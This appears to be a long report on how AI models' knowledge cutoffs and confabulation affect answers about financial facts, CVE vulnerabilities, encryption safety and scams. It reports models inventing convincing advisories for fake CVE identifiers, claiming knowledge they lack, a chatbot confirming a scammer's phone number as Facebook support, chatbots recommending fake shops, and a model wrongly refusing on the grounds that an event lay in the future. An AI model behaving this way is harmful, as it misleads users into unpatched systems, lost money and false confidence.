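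A more recent test, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), covers models now in use. It has 200 multiple-choice questions about financial news and market data for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The researchers fitted each model's monthly scores with a curve that slopes from a high level to a low one, and recorded the first month at the low level. For GPT-6 Astra that month was June 2026, so the model still had some knowledge of May, although OpenAI gives its cutoff as 30 April. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached the low level in June, more than three months after its stated cutoff of 16 February, though this estimate shifted by up to three months when the researchers resampled the questions. Training on newer text after the main pretraining run could explain the extra months.

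How gradually a model's accuracy falls matters as much as when it reaches its low level. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in June 2026, the month that Anthropic states, but its accuracy had been falling since October 2025. The month also varied by subject, from March 2026 for movements of whole markets to June for industries and supply chains and August for economic policy. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached its low level in March 2026, as stated, but its accuracy had not been much higher before. It fell by 10 percentage points between the first and last four months of the period tested, compared with 50 for GPT-6 Astra. The small drop fits Google DeepMind's warning that the model's knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025.

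Old copies of web pages also make it harder to tell where a model's knowledge ends. An earlier method checks which dated version of Wikipedia articles a model predicts best. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied it to the larger OLMo 2, whose data ran to December 2023, the best match was September 2018. Pęzik and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the many outdated and duplicate pages in web collections. The method missed the end of the training data by more than five years, but it may be a better guide to which version of a fact the model is likely to repeat, because a model can learn the news of 2023 and also the 2018 version of an encyclopedia article.

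Pęzik and colleagues also give an example in which an undetected gap affects safety. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, but nothing in the question suggested a recent change in the rules. The model answered from older US standards that allowed more lead and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

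### What models claim to know

Published cutoffs would matter less if models could report which facts they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can, using FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. The researchers built the dataset for investors who test trading models on past data, because a model that already knows how prices moved will look like a good forecaster.

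The researchers asked about each fact in several ways. One was a plain multiple-choice question, such as what US inflation was in June 2023, with the options 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 per cent. Another listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. The model's choice therefore included both an answer and a claim about whether it knew the answer, and the researchers could compare that claim with its performance on the plain question.

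Two controls stop a model from scoring well without knowing the facts. Many figures hardly change from month to month, so a model could often be right by choosing the option nearest to last month's value. The researchers dropped the 47 per cent of numerical facts for which that works. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78 per cent of months, so they averaged the scores for rises, cuts and no change, and always answering "unchanged" scores only a third. This left 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing would score about 27 per cent.

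The table gives results for the four largest models. The share of right answers covers the controlled facts, and the share of facts a model claimed to know covers all 2,226. The last three columns give the quarter in which accuracy faded, the quarter in which claims of knowledge faded, and the developer's stated cutoff.

| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know | Right when claiming to know | Right when denying it | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Stated cutoff |
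|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5's claims to know a fact are informative, because it was right far more often when it made them. But it also chose the correct value for 61 per cent of the facts it claimed not to know. The gap between how often it was right and how often it claimed to know was widest for share prices, at 59 per cent against 5 per cent. For instance, it answered that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct figure of $55.51.

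Qian and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5 know more than they report. Part of the gap may come from the question format. A person might recognise the right price among four options without being able to recite it, and could honestly choose "I do not know this value". The distinction hardly matters to an investor, because the answer leaks into the test either way. An assistant that understates its knowledge of a threat does little harm, since the worst result is an unnecessary search or warning.

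It is more dangerous for a model to claim to know things from after its knowledge ends, and the models differ in how often they do so. GPT-5 denied knowing practically all of the 231 controlled facts from after its boundary. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o denied 96 and 97 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B denied only 78 per cent of 629, so it claimed to know roughly 140 facts from a period in which its accuracy was close to chance. Two smaller Qwen models did worse overall. They claimed to know about 70 per cent of all the facts but answered only 36 or 37 per cent of the controlled ones correctly.

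Llama's knowledge of these facts faded in mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff, but its claims to know them continued for seven more quarters. The date when knowledge fades depends on the kind of fact. On the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's scores dropped in February and September 2023. Front-page news appears in far more documents than a share's closing price, so a model's knowledge of it probably extends to a later date. A warning about a new scam, with only one or two local reports, may be more like the share price.

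The estimated boundary also depends partly on the rule used to find it. Qian and colleagues place it at the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between chance and the model's level for 2015 to 2020. For a model that scored 60 per cent on that period, the midpoint is 43.5 per cent. When the researchers lowered the thresholds, Llama's gap between knowledge and claims stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six. The finding about Llama is therefore fairly secure, but the close agreement for GPT-4o depends on the threshold.

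The researchers also tested whether a date in the prompt makes claims more accurate. They told each model to assume it was the last day of the month before the fact in question and to predict the outcome. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, while its accuracy only went from 76 to 75 per cent. The model described its answers as predictions but still used what it had learned. Telling assistants to mention their old training data could fail in the same way, by producing more warnings without making the model better at identifying which answers need one.

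### Asking a model for its own cutoff

Assistants asked when their knowledge ends often give a date that is too early. In the tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, eight months before its second drop. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured boundary. Several unrelated models also gave September 2021, which was the true cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. They may have learned the date from text written by or about ChatGPT.

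Newer models can do better. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 for its cutoff, it gave October 2024, a month after the date its developer states and close to the measured one. Llama-3.3-70B gave its stated cutoff exactly, but its knowledge of the financial facts had faded long before then, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model's knowledge is reliable up to that date.

A model can also err by placing its knowledge cutoff too early, and may then refuse to discuss events that its training covered. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a report by Simon Willison that Google's image model Nano Banana, asked in September 2025 about the events of December 2024, replied that this date was in the future. The model's documented cutoff was June 2025.

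Models vary widely in how often they decline to answer questions past their knowledge boundary. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" when it did not know the answer. On questions after the last measured drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 per cent of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 32 per cent and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 13 per cent. Most of the answers they did attempt were wrong. Models from the same developer can also differ. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that when Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a right answer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, it gave a wrong one 88 per cent of the time instead of declining.

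These tests are probably easier for models than ordinary use. Questions about dated news and monthly prices usually contain a date or name an event the model may not recognise. People who ask whether a letter is genuine or which version of a program is safe seldom mention a date, so the model has to infer that the answer depends on the date.

### Working out the age of an answer

To tell whether an answer is stale, a model needs today's date, its effective cutoff for that kind of fact, and some indication of whether it has the fact at all. An error in either of the first two can completely change the result.

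Suppose a program receives three security updates a year on average, at irregular intervals. The chance that a version is still the newest after t years is about e^(−3t), where e is roughly 2.718. If a user asks about the program in December 2026 and the model's knowledge actually ends in October 2025, the gap is fourteen months, and the latest version in its training data has about a 3 per cent chance of being current. If the model counts from a stated cutoff of June 2026 instead, the gap shrinks to six months and the estimate rises to 22 per cent. If it assumes, as Gemini 3 did, that no time has passed since its training data ended, the gap is zero and the estimate is 100 per cent.

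A developer can supply the date automatically, along with a measured knowledge cutoff, which is more reliable than the model's own report. Separate cutoffs for each subject would be better still, since Claude Haiku 5.5's cutoffs for markets and economic policy were far apart. The assistant also needs information about how quickly a fact changes, because a browser needs an update every few weeks and a boiling point never does. Researchers have looked inside models for a signal that a particular fact has changed.

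The calculation doesn't apply to a threat that first appeared after the cutoff, because the model has no old fact whose age it could estimate. It has to recognise that it has no information about the threat. GPT-5 did this for nearly every financial fact past its knowledge boundary, but those questions named the month.

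## Software vulnerabilities published after training

A new software vulnerability should be easier for an assistant to recognise than a new scam, because most publicly known flaws have an identifier in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue that includes a year, such as CVE-2026-51302. If a model's knowledge ends in 2025, the year in this identifier indicates that the model probably has no information about the flaw. In tests, models have still often described flaws whose identifiers were dated after their training.

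The catalogue also grows too fast for training to keep up. Clubic reported 100,000 entries for 2026 up to mid-November, which is over 300 a day. At that rate, a model whose knowledge ends in June had missed more than 40,000 of them by then.

### How an entry changes over its life

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue and authorises other organisations, many of them software makers, to issue identifiers for particular products. Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the maker, or fills in MITRE's public form if no authorised organisation covers the product. The issuer often reserves an identifier while the maker is still working on a fix, so the public record may at first contain little more than the number. Later the issuer publishes a short description, the affected product and versions, and links to further information.

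Other bodies then add to the record. The US standards agency, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which gives many flaws a severity score from 0 to 10. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adds its own assessment, including whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Any of these details can change. Researchers may discover that older versions have the same flaw, the first fix may prove incomplete, or criminals may start exploiting the flaw.

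The issuer can also reject an entry, for instance because it duplicates another or because the reported behaviour was not a flaw. The number then stays in the catalogue with a rejection notice. A model's training data may describe an entry at any of these stages and may not mention that a later stage exists.

### Why an identifier invites invention

A vulnerability's CVE identifier consists of the letters CVE, a year and a number of at least four digits. Neighbouring numbers can belong to unrelated products, so the identifier doesn't show what the flaw is. Advisories are written in much the same way, naming a product, a range of versions, a familiar type of flaw and what an attacker could do with it. A model trained on thousands of them can write a convincing advisory for any CVE identifier.

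*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT responded to real and fake vulnerability identifiers between April and June 2024. The study used 100 real identifiers from GitHub's advisory database and 100 randomly generated ones that did not appear in the National Vulnerability Database. ChatGPT wrote an advisory for each, with a title, product, severity, type of flaw, publication date and description. One evaluator judged whether a reader could believe each advisory, and passed 96 of those for real identifiers and 97 of those for fake ones. When asked whether the fake identifiers were real, ChatGPT did not flag any of them.

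ChatGPT did almost as badly on the real flaws. Of its 100 descriptions, 95 were unrelated to the actual advisory, and none came close to matching it. The flaws were already public, so a knowledge cutoff can't be the only cause. When given genuine advisories and asked for their identifiers, ChatGPT got 94 of 100 right. A model can match the many distinctive words in a description to something it has learned, but an identifier contains only digits.

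The researchers also gave ChatGPT the advisories it had written for the real identifiers and asked which flaws they described. It returned the original identifier once in 100 attempts. As a crude check, a developer could ask for an advisory and then ask in a fresh conversation which identifier it belongs to, a test that an invented advisory would nearly always fail.

The test probably exaggerates how often an ordinary user would have received a made-up answer with no warning, because the prompt told ChatGPT to fill in the labels "without other text", which ruled out any caveat. The evaluator's standard was also doubtful, because it counted an advisory as unreliable if its publication year differed from the year in its identifier. The paper's own example of a genuine advisory, for a flaw in the automation program Jenkins, would have failed this standard because its identifier is from 2016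 and it was published in May 2022.

### What a confabulation rate of 100 per cent means

*HalluCVE*, a benchmark published in a Thai engineering journal in 2026, tested five models on 1,000 vulnerability entries from 2022 to 2026, some published before the models' training cutoffs and some after. It describes confabulation as near-universal on entries published after a model's cutoff, with rates of up to 100 per cent. It also found that models frequently answered with high confidence when they should have declined.

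That figure measures willingness to abstain more than knowledge. A model that has never encountered an entry has almost no chance of guessing the right product, version and type of flaw, so nearly every answer it attempts will be wrong. If it declines 40 questions out of 100, its confabulation rate will be about 60 per cent. A rate of 100 per cent means it declined none, which is plausible given how seldom some models declined in the news tests by Pęzik and colleagues. But "up to" means the figure is the worst result, and a developer could lower the rate a great deal by training a model to decline, without teaching it about any of the flaws.

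The benchmark's other headline figure is harder to interpret. Its Hallucination Index averaged between 0.480 and 0.820 for the five models, and it draws on four signals that can each go wrong in a different way:

- An entailment test checks whether one text follows from another. If the reference is a two-line CVE description, a correct extra detail from the maker's advisory will not follow from it.
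- Lexical alignment compares the facts and wording of the answer with the reference. It should catch a wrong version number, but it may penalise a good paraphrase.
- In self-reflection, a language model acts as judge. Unless it receives the official record, it may know no more about a new flaw than the model that gave the answer.
- Cross-model divergence measures disagreement between models. Five models that each invent a product will usually disagree, which makes this a useful sign of invention. But if one model is right and four are wrong, the correct answer will also look like an outlier.

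The index is better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them misleads a user. An index of 0.82, for example, doesn't mean that 82 per cent of a model's answers were false. The finding about new entries is more reliable because it depends on the simpler question of whether the model described a flaw it couldn't have known about.

### Giving the model the record

The obvious remedy is to fetch the official record and have the model answer from it. By 2024 researchers were building systems that also documented the source of each piece of information and made the model criticise its answer before showing it. Checking whether an answer matches the record is easier than working out what the model remembers.

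A model's training cutoff seems to matter little once the model has a vulnerability's record. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, presented by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues at a security workshop in February 2026, tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 192 flaws from before 1 August 2023 and 192 from after 1 November 2023. The older group fell before all three models' cutoffs, and the newer group after them. Each prompt included the flaw's description, often with further text such as security mailing-list posts. The models answered four questions that help an organisation decide what to fix first, such as whether anyone was exploiting the flaw and whether an attacker could automate the attack.

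The models did slightly better on the newer flaws, which they could not have learned about in training. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.44 for these flaws and 0.39 for the older ones. If the cutoff made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7.5 per cent of the time. That figure is unreliable because the calculation treated 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as separate samples, although they all used the same two sets of flaws.

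Al Haddad and colleagues suspect that revisions explain the gap. A model may have learned an early account of an older flaw that was later corrected, and this outdated account may interfere with the correct description in the prompt. For a newer flaw, the model has only the description in the prompt. The researchers did not examine the models' internals or training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

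Errors in the answer key could produce the same result. The researchers marked most answers against CISA's labels. They mention a 2019 flaw that CISA lists as having no known exploitation, even though a public database contains at least a demonstration of an attack. A model that correctly recalled the demonstration would be marked wrong. Such discrepancies have had more time to accumulate for older flaws.

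The scores were low for flaws published before and after the training cutoff. Al Haddad and colleagues count 0.5 to 0.8 as moderate, and only some combinations scored that high. Gemini did best, scoring 0.82 on whether anyone was exploiting the newer flaws. These were small, cheap models from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Still, judging how urgent a flaw is takes a different skill from reading its official record, so an assistant that finds the right page can still give bad advice.

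### When the record describes a flaw that does not exist

Fetching the record also fails, for a different reason, when the issuer has rejected the entry. Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs* explains why, using rejected entries about its own product, a program for running AI models. A rejected entry's title still names an attack, and its severity score, product and version range often remain. A model asked to summarise the page finds a dozen fields that describe a current flaw and only one sentence, in the description, that withdraws the entry, so it reports the flaw as current.

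On 30 October 2026, the vulnerability site BaseFortify still showed an AI-written summary of how an attacker could exploit CVE-2024-7959 and gave the flaw a severity of 7.7, although a badge on the same page marked the entry as rejected. In August, Open WebUI found that another site, Vulners, was responding to a rejected entry by advising readers to upgrade to a patched version, which didn't exist because there had been nothing to patch.

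An assistant that cites either page would give a wrong answer with a source attached, and another system might then cite the assistant. This is easy to prevent because each official record has a field for its state, which the software can read before the model writes anything. If the entry is rejected, the model should report only that fact, who rejected it, when, and ideally why, because an entry rejected as a duplicate may point to a real flaw under another number.

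The check on the record's state would not have caught a batch of entries about SQLite, a database program built into a vast number of phones and browsers. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published advisories reporting flaws in it, and the National Vulnerability Database rated several as critical. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog compared the advisories with SQLite's source code and ran the supplied attack examples, none of which caused a crash. The table gives the main discrepancy in each advisory.

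| Entry | Severity | What JFrog found |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The function at fault did not exist in the version named |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The update said to fix the flaw made no change to the relevant file |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines were a comment and an unrelated instruction |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The function at fault did not exist in the version named |
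| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The function had a different number of inputs from the one described |

JFrog examined 55 advisories from the same account and judged 54 to be fabrications. It also ran the text through an AI-writing detector, which classed it as machine-made. Such detectors are unreliable, but the finding of fabrication doesn't depend on them, because the text cites line 3555 of a file that has only 2,706 lines.

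According to Berger, the entries got through because MITRE's form does not verify who is submitting and no later step requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. NIST's analysts used to examine new entries by hand, but the agency cut back in February 2024 because of a surge in reports. Red Hat, a large distributor of Linux software, first gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum severity score of 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later. An assistant could have found several respected sources that seemed to agree about a nonexistent flaw because they had all relied on the same advisory.

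Software makers see the same problem before it reaches the catalogue. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. By mid-2025, about 20 per cent of the reports sent to its reward programme were low-quality AI text, and only about 5 per cent were valid. cURL's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the programme in January 2026.

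Their survey also covers the opposite gap. Developers often fix real flaws without requesting an identifier or publishing an advisory, so a search for an official record finds nothing. To avoid the mistake behind the Maduro denials, an assistant should report only that it found no published entry, since the developer may have reserved an identifier or fixed the flaw quietly.

The Swedish security company Truesec concluded from the SQLite case that CVE entries and severity scores may be less reliable than before for deciding what to patch first. It also noted that reports of flaws known to be under attack had not risen with the total number of reports. Evidence of real attacks may therefore be a better guide to urgency than a high score on an entry only a few days old.

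### "Am I affected by this CVE?"

The Jenkins flaw from 2016 shows how much can depend on a single line of the record. According to the advisory, CVE-2016-3722 affects "Jenkins before 2.3 and LTS before 1.651.2". LTS is a separate edition that receives fixes for longer. Suppose a user runs LTS 1.651.2 and asks whether the flaw affects them. An assistant that answers from memory might invent a different flaw altogether. One that reads only the first half of the line will answer yes, since 1.651.2 is lower than 2.3. The correct answer is no, because that edition received its fix in 1.651.2. (A ten-year-old version will have other flaws, and a good answer would mention that too.)

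An assistant with a search tool should first check that the vulnerability's entry exists and is not marked as rejected. It can then compare the affected product, edition and version with the user's. If the user has not given a version, the assistant should ask for it or explain how to find it, since the answer depends on it.

The maker's advisory comes next, because it can override the version range in the catalogue. Linux distributors, for instance, often add a security fix to an old version of a program without upgrading it, so the version number still looks vulnerable after the flaw is gone. The advisory may also include the fact that the flaw matters only when a certain feature is on, or a temporary measure for people who cannot update yet.

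The catalogue gives CVE-2026-51302, one of the SQLite entries, a critical score, but SQLite's own security page did not list it when JFrog checked. The assistant should report this conflict, add that JFrog found the supposedly faulty function missing from the version named, and advise against emergency measures such as taking a service offline. A software maker's page might not yet list a genuine flaw published that morning, so the assistant should give a missing listing less weight when the entry is hours old and more when someone has checked the code.

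Without a search tool, the assistant can say little about a new vulnerability identifier. It can explain that it has no information on the entry, direct the user to the official record and the software maker's security page, and recommend installing any pending updates. It should not name a product or a safe version, even as a guess. If the guess is wrong, a user who runs something else would conclude that they are unaffected and could leave a vulnerability unpatched for months.

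### "Is this encryption still safe?"

A CVE entry seldom settles whether encryption is safe, and a research result may change the right answer. Two developments in late 2026 show how an assistant could overstate or understate the safety of encryption.

RSA is an older method that still protects many connections and digital signatures. An RSA public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the key. Longer numbers are harder to factor. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers that researchers have used to measure progress. From 2020 until the end of August 2026, the record stood at 829 bits. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition then factored an 862-bit number, as Cook reported in *New RSA number factored* (2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, working with Claude, factored an 896-bit number.

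The assistant can check the second claim itself, whatever its cutoff, and more easily than it could check most new facts. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, and a computer can instantly multiply them and compare the product with the challenge number.

The stale answer would be that nobody has publicly factored anything above 829 bits, so a 1,024-bit key has a wide margin. The usual estimate of the work needed to factor a number N with the best known method for ordinary computers is about

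exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. By this estimate a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as an 829-bit one, but only about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. The true costs also depend on hardware and software. Ivezic reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that both records came from AI agents adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Weis concluded that many organizations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

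*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents and a group of cryptographers made attacks on 1,024-bit keys even cheaper. Reassuring someone who uses such a key would therefore be a serious error. It would have been poor advice before September too, because standards bodies had long advised against keys of this length. An assistant that repeated their advice would have served the user better than one that reasoned from the record.

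By the same formula, a 2,048-bit number, the common size today, takes about 35 billion times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, so the September records don't put it within reach of ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could break it, which is one reason US federal agencies plan to phase out methods such as RSA by 2030, as CyberScoop reports. Anyone using a 1,024-bit key needs to replace it now, but for a 2,048-bit key, a plan to replace it is enough.

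A search could have misled an assistant in the first days after Lu's announcement. Scientific American supposed that Lu had drawn primes at random and tried dividing the number by each. The number's two prime factors have 130 digits each, and there are more than 10^127 primes of that length, so no computer could succeed this way. An assistant that repeated this explanation would imply that luck alone can break RSA, which would be alarming for keys of any size.

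The clearer false alarm involved newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Several of them rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack that an AI model had found on some of these problems. An assistant that read only that an AI had found an attack on "post-quantum encryption" might tell users to stop moving to it.

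CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the new attack needs "vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks" against NIST's current lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Those earlier attacks were already far beyond practical reach. The new attack matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly as the lattice problem gets larger.

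As a hypothetical example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At a size of 512, the old attack needs 2^128 steps and the new one needs 2^729, so the new one is far slower. At a size of 16,384, the old attack needs 2^4096 steps and the new one needs 2^2744, so the new one is far faster, though still impossible to run. A headline about a faster attack would therefore be misleading about the sizes people use, even though it would be true of very large problems.

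NIST (2026) assessed the results and announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It also urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum methods, citing reports from Anthropic and the US National Security Agency. The day before, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies had backed the same advice from the US government in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Delay would keep people on older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

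Similar confusion had arisen in July, when Claude broke small challenge keys for HAWK, a signature method that NIST was still considering, and improved an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that no deployed system was affected. The AES attack worked on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needed 2^105 specially chosen messages. To answer a worried user, an assistant has to establish whether the attack breaks the algorithm they use, at the same key size and in its full form.

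As of early December 2026, the answer to the user's question about ML-KEM or ML-DSA is therefore reassuring. The published attack does not threaten the standards in practice, and people should keep adopting them, at the highest security level their systems can support. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon and does not yet know whether that will make the standards easier to break. A model trained on December's statements could keep repeating them after an improved attack had made them false.

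## Current scams and fake shops

A software flaw usually has an identifier and an official record that an assistant can look up, but a scam has neither. Someone who pastes a suspicious text message into an assistant supplies a few dozen words and perhaps a link. The assistant has to judge the message from what it learned about fraud in training, or search the web, where fraudsters also publish.

### What lasts in a fraud and what changes

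For a fraud to pay, the victim has to send money or hand over access before anyone checks the story, and the money has to be hard to recover afterwards. Fraudsters can't easily work around these requirements, but they can replace the name on the message and the link inside it with almost no effort. A model's general advice about fraud therefore stays useful longer than its knowledge of particular names and links.

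| Feature | How fast it changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to act at once | Slowly | It leaves the victim no time to check |
| A request for secrecy | Slowly | It keeps away relatives and bank staff who might spot the fraud |
| Payment by bank transfer, gift card or cryptocurrency | Slowly | The victim can rarely get the money back |
| A request for a one-time code | Slowly | The code lets the fraudster into an account |
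| The company or agency named | Within weeks | Fraudsters follow the news and the season |
| Fraudsters' web addresses and phone numbers | Within days | Providers block them, and new ones are cheap |
| Where to report fraud | Every few years | Governments rename and merge their services |

iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’ — And Don’t Trust AI Search for Numbers* covers the FBI's advice to "take a beat" before responding, which is meant to counter the pressure to act quickly. The advice works equally well against a fake toll message and a fake Amazon invoice, and will probably work against whatever scams replace them.

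Some warning signs of scams are no longer reliable. Advice pages long listed bad spelling, but Kathy Stokes, who directs fraud prevention at AARP, an American organisation for older people, says AI "takes every red flag out of the equation", grammar included. A model trained on the old advice may treat good grammar as evidence that a message is genuine. Reporting channels also change. Report Fraud has replaced Action Fraud as the service for British victims, but an older model will probably still give the old name. A helpline number that a developer writes into an assistant's instructions can also go out of date.

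### Judging a scam the model has never seen

Suppose that half of all unexpected messages demanding a small fee are fraudulent, and that 40 per cent of the fraudulent ones but only 2 per cent of the genuine ones give the reader less than a day to pay. The probability that a message with such a deadline is fraudulent is then 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or about 95 per cent. A model can work this out without knowing about the particular scam.

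Reassurance is much harder to justify this way, because the absence of warning signs is only weak evidence of honesty, even though their presence is strong evidence of fraud. If the message sets no such deadline, the probability of fraud falls only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.98), or 38 per cent. That is still far above the threshold of one in 400, below which reassurance was the better choice for the meter letter.

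Honest businesses also use some of the same pressure tactics. A Tom's Guide reporter who bought from a fake shop found through ChatGPT lists "Sale ends in 10 minutes!" as a warning sign, but admits that plenty of legitimate sites do this. Other frauds show few of the usual signs. A cloned shop can look like any other shop, and victims ring a fake helpline themselves, so they never receive an unexpected message.

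The method fails when the user supplies only a phone number or a web address. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious number for Facebook support through Google and asked the chatbot of Meta, Facebook's owner, whether it was a Facebook helpline. The chatbot said that it was and that Meta listed it as a contact, but the number belonged to a scammer. A phone number, like the digits in a CVE identifier, contains nothing to reason from, so a model that can't look it up should say that it doesn't know.

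A direct test of this kind of reasoning would mix scams first reported after a model's cutoff with genuine messages, then compare the model's verdicts with its verdicts on older scams. An experiment with AI shopping agents, which choose and buy products for the user, comes fairly close. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models made 6,156 shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal 37 per cent of the time. Claude Opus never bought it, so if every model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42 per cent of the time.

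Because the deal was obviously fake, a model could refuse it without any recent knowledge. The gap between Claude Opus and the rest probably reflects how readily each model applied what it already knew about fraud. The result is weak evidence about how models handle convincing fakes, and it doesn't compare old scams with new ones. The larger studies of 2025 and 2026 instead measured how often assistants send people to bad sites and phone numbers.

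### Fake shops in shopping answers

In September 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock. The questions included where to buy the brand, whether it shipped abroad and what regional websites it had. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 per cent included it without comment and 9 per cent warned against it.

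These data come from Podqi, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI software that protects brands' intellectual property. It had raised $3.2 million from investors by March 2025 (Axios, 2025). Podqi also defined risk broadly. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, explains that it counted sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses as well as shops impersonating a brand. It counted a site even if the chatbot mentioned it only as a warning, so the 15 per cent figure is not the chance that Perplexity sends a shopper to a scam shop.

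Even so, the chatbots often gave bad advice. Podqi collected 6,795 answers, and about 9 per cent contained a risky site. Of those, 57 per cent recommended the site, so roughly one answer in twenty sent the shopper to a risky site. ChatGPT was the most likely to warn the user, and did so in 24 per cent of its risky answers. If Podqi divided its questions evenly among the three chatbots, ChatGPT gave about 43 of the study's 55 or so warnings, and the other two together warned in only about 3 per cent of their risky answers.

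An abandoned web address can become more dangerous after a chatbot recommends it. The address may lead nowhere at the time, but a fraudster can buy it a month later and set up a fake shop there. Shoppers who saved the answer, and websites that copied it, then have a link to the fake shop.

The chatbots gave risky addresses in 16 per cent of their answers to questions about regional sites and international delivery. They sometimes invented a regional site for a brand that had none. Perplexity once called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones.

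The overall rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent between the study's two rounds, both in September. The chatbots' makers may have improved their filters, or hosting companies may have removed some of the shops. Podqi used prepared questions, so its figures don't measure how many real shoppers followed such links or lost money. Google and OpenAI replied that they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its results in independent tests but conceded that no service is perfectly accurate.

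Ask Silver, a British service that checks suspected scams for the public, asked ChatGPT for popular bags from Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. The reply listed products, prices and sources, but some sources were clones of the retailer's site offering up to 80 per cent off. Their addresses added a word such as "official" or "London" to the brand's name. The brand's recent history helped the fraudsters. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) reports that Ask Silver also found fake versions of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain that was still trading. The clones took orders and payment details but delivered nothing, according to TechSpot.

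Russell & Bromley went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next bought it. Anna Jones of Ask Silver pointed out that the brand no longer had an official website, though shoppers would keep looking for one. A model trained before January 2026 would have learned that the site existed. If a user asked about the bags, the model would have no reason not to look for the retailer's own shop, and that search might find little except clones.

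Jones thought that scammers might also have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT by planting false content in the data it draws on. OpenAI's remedy was to remove the sites from its search index, which suggests that search was the source, because removing them would not change anything the model had learned in training.

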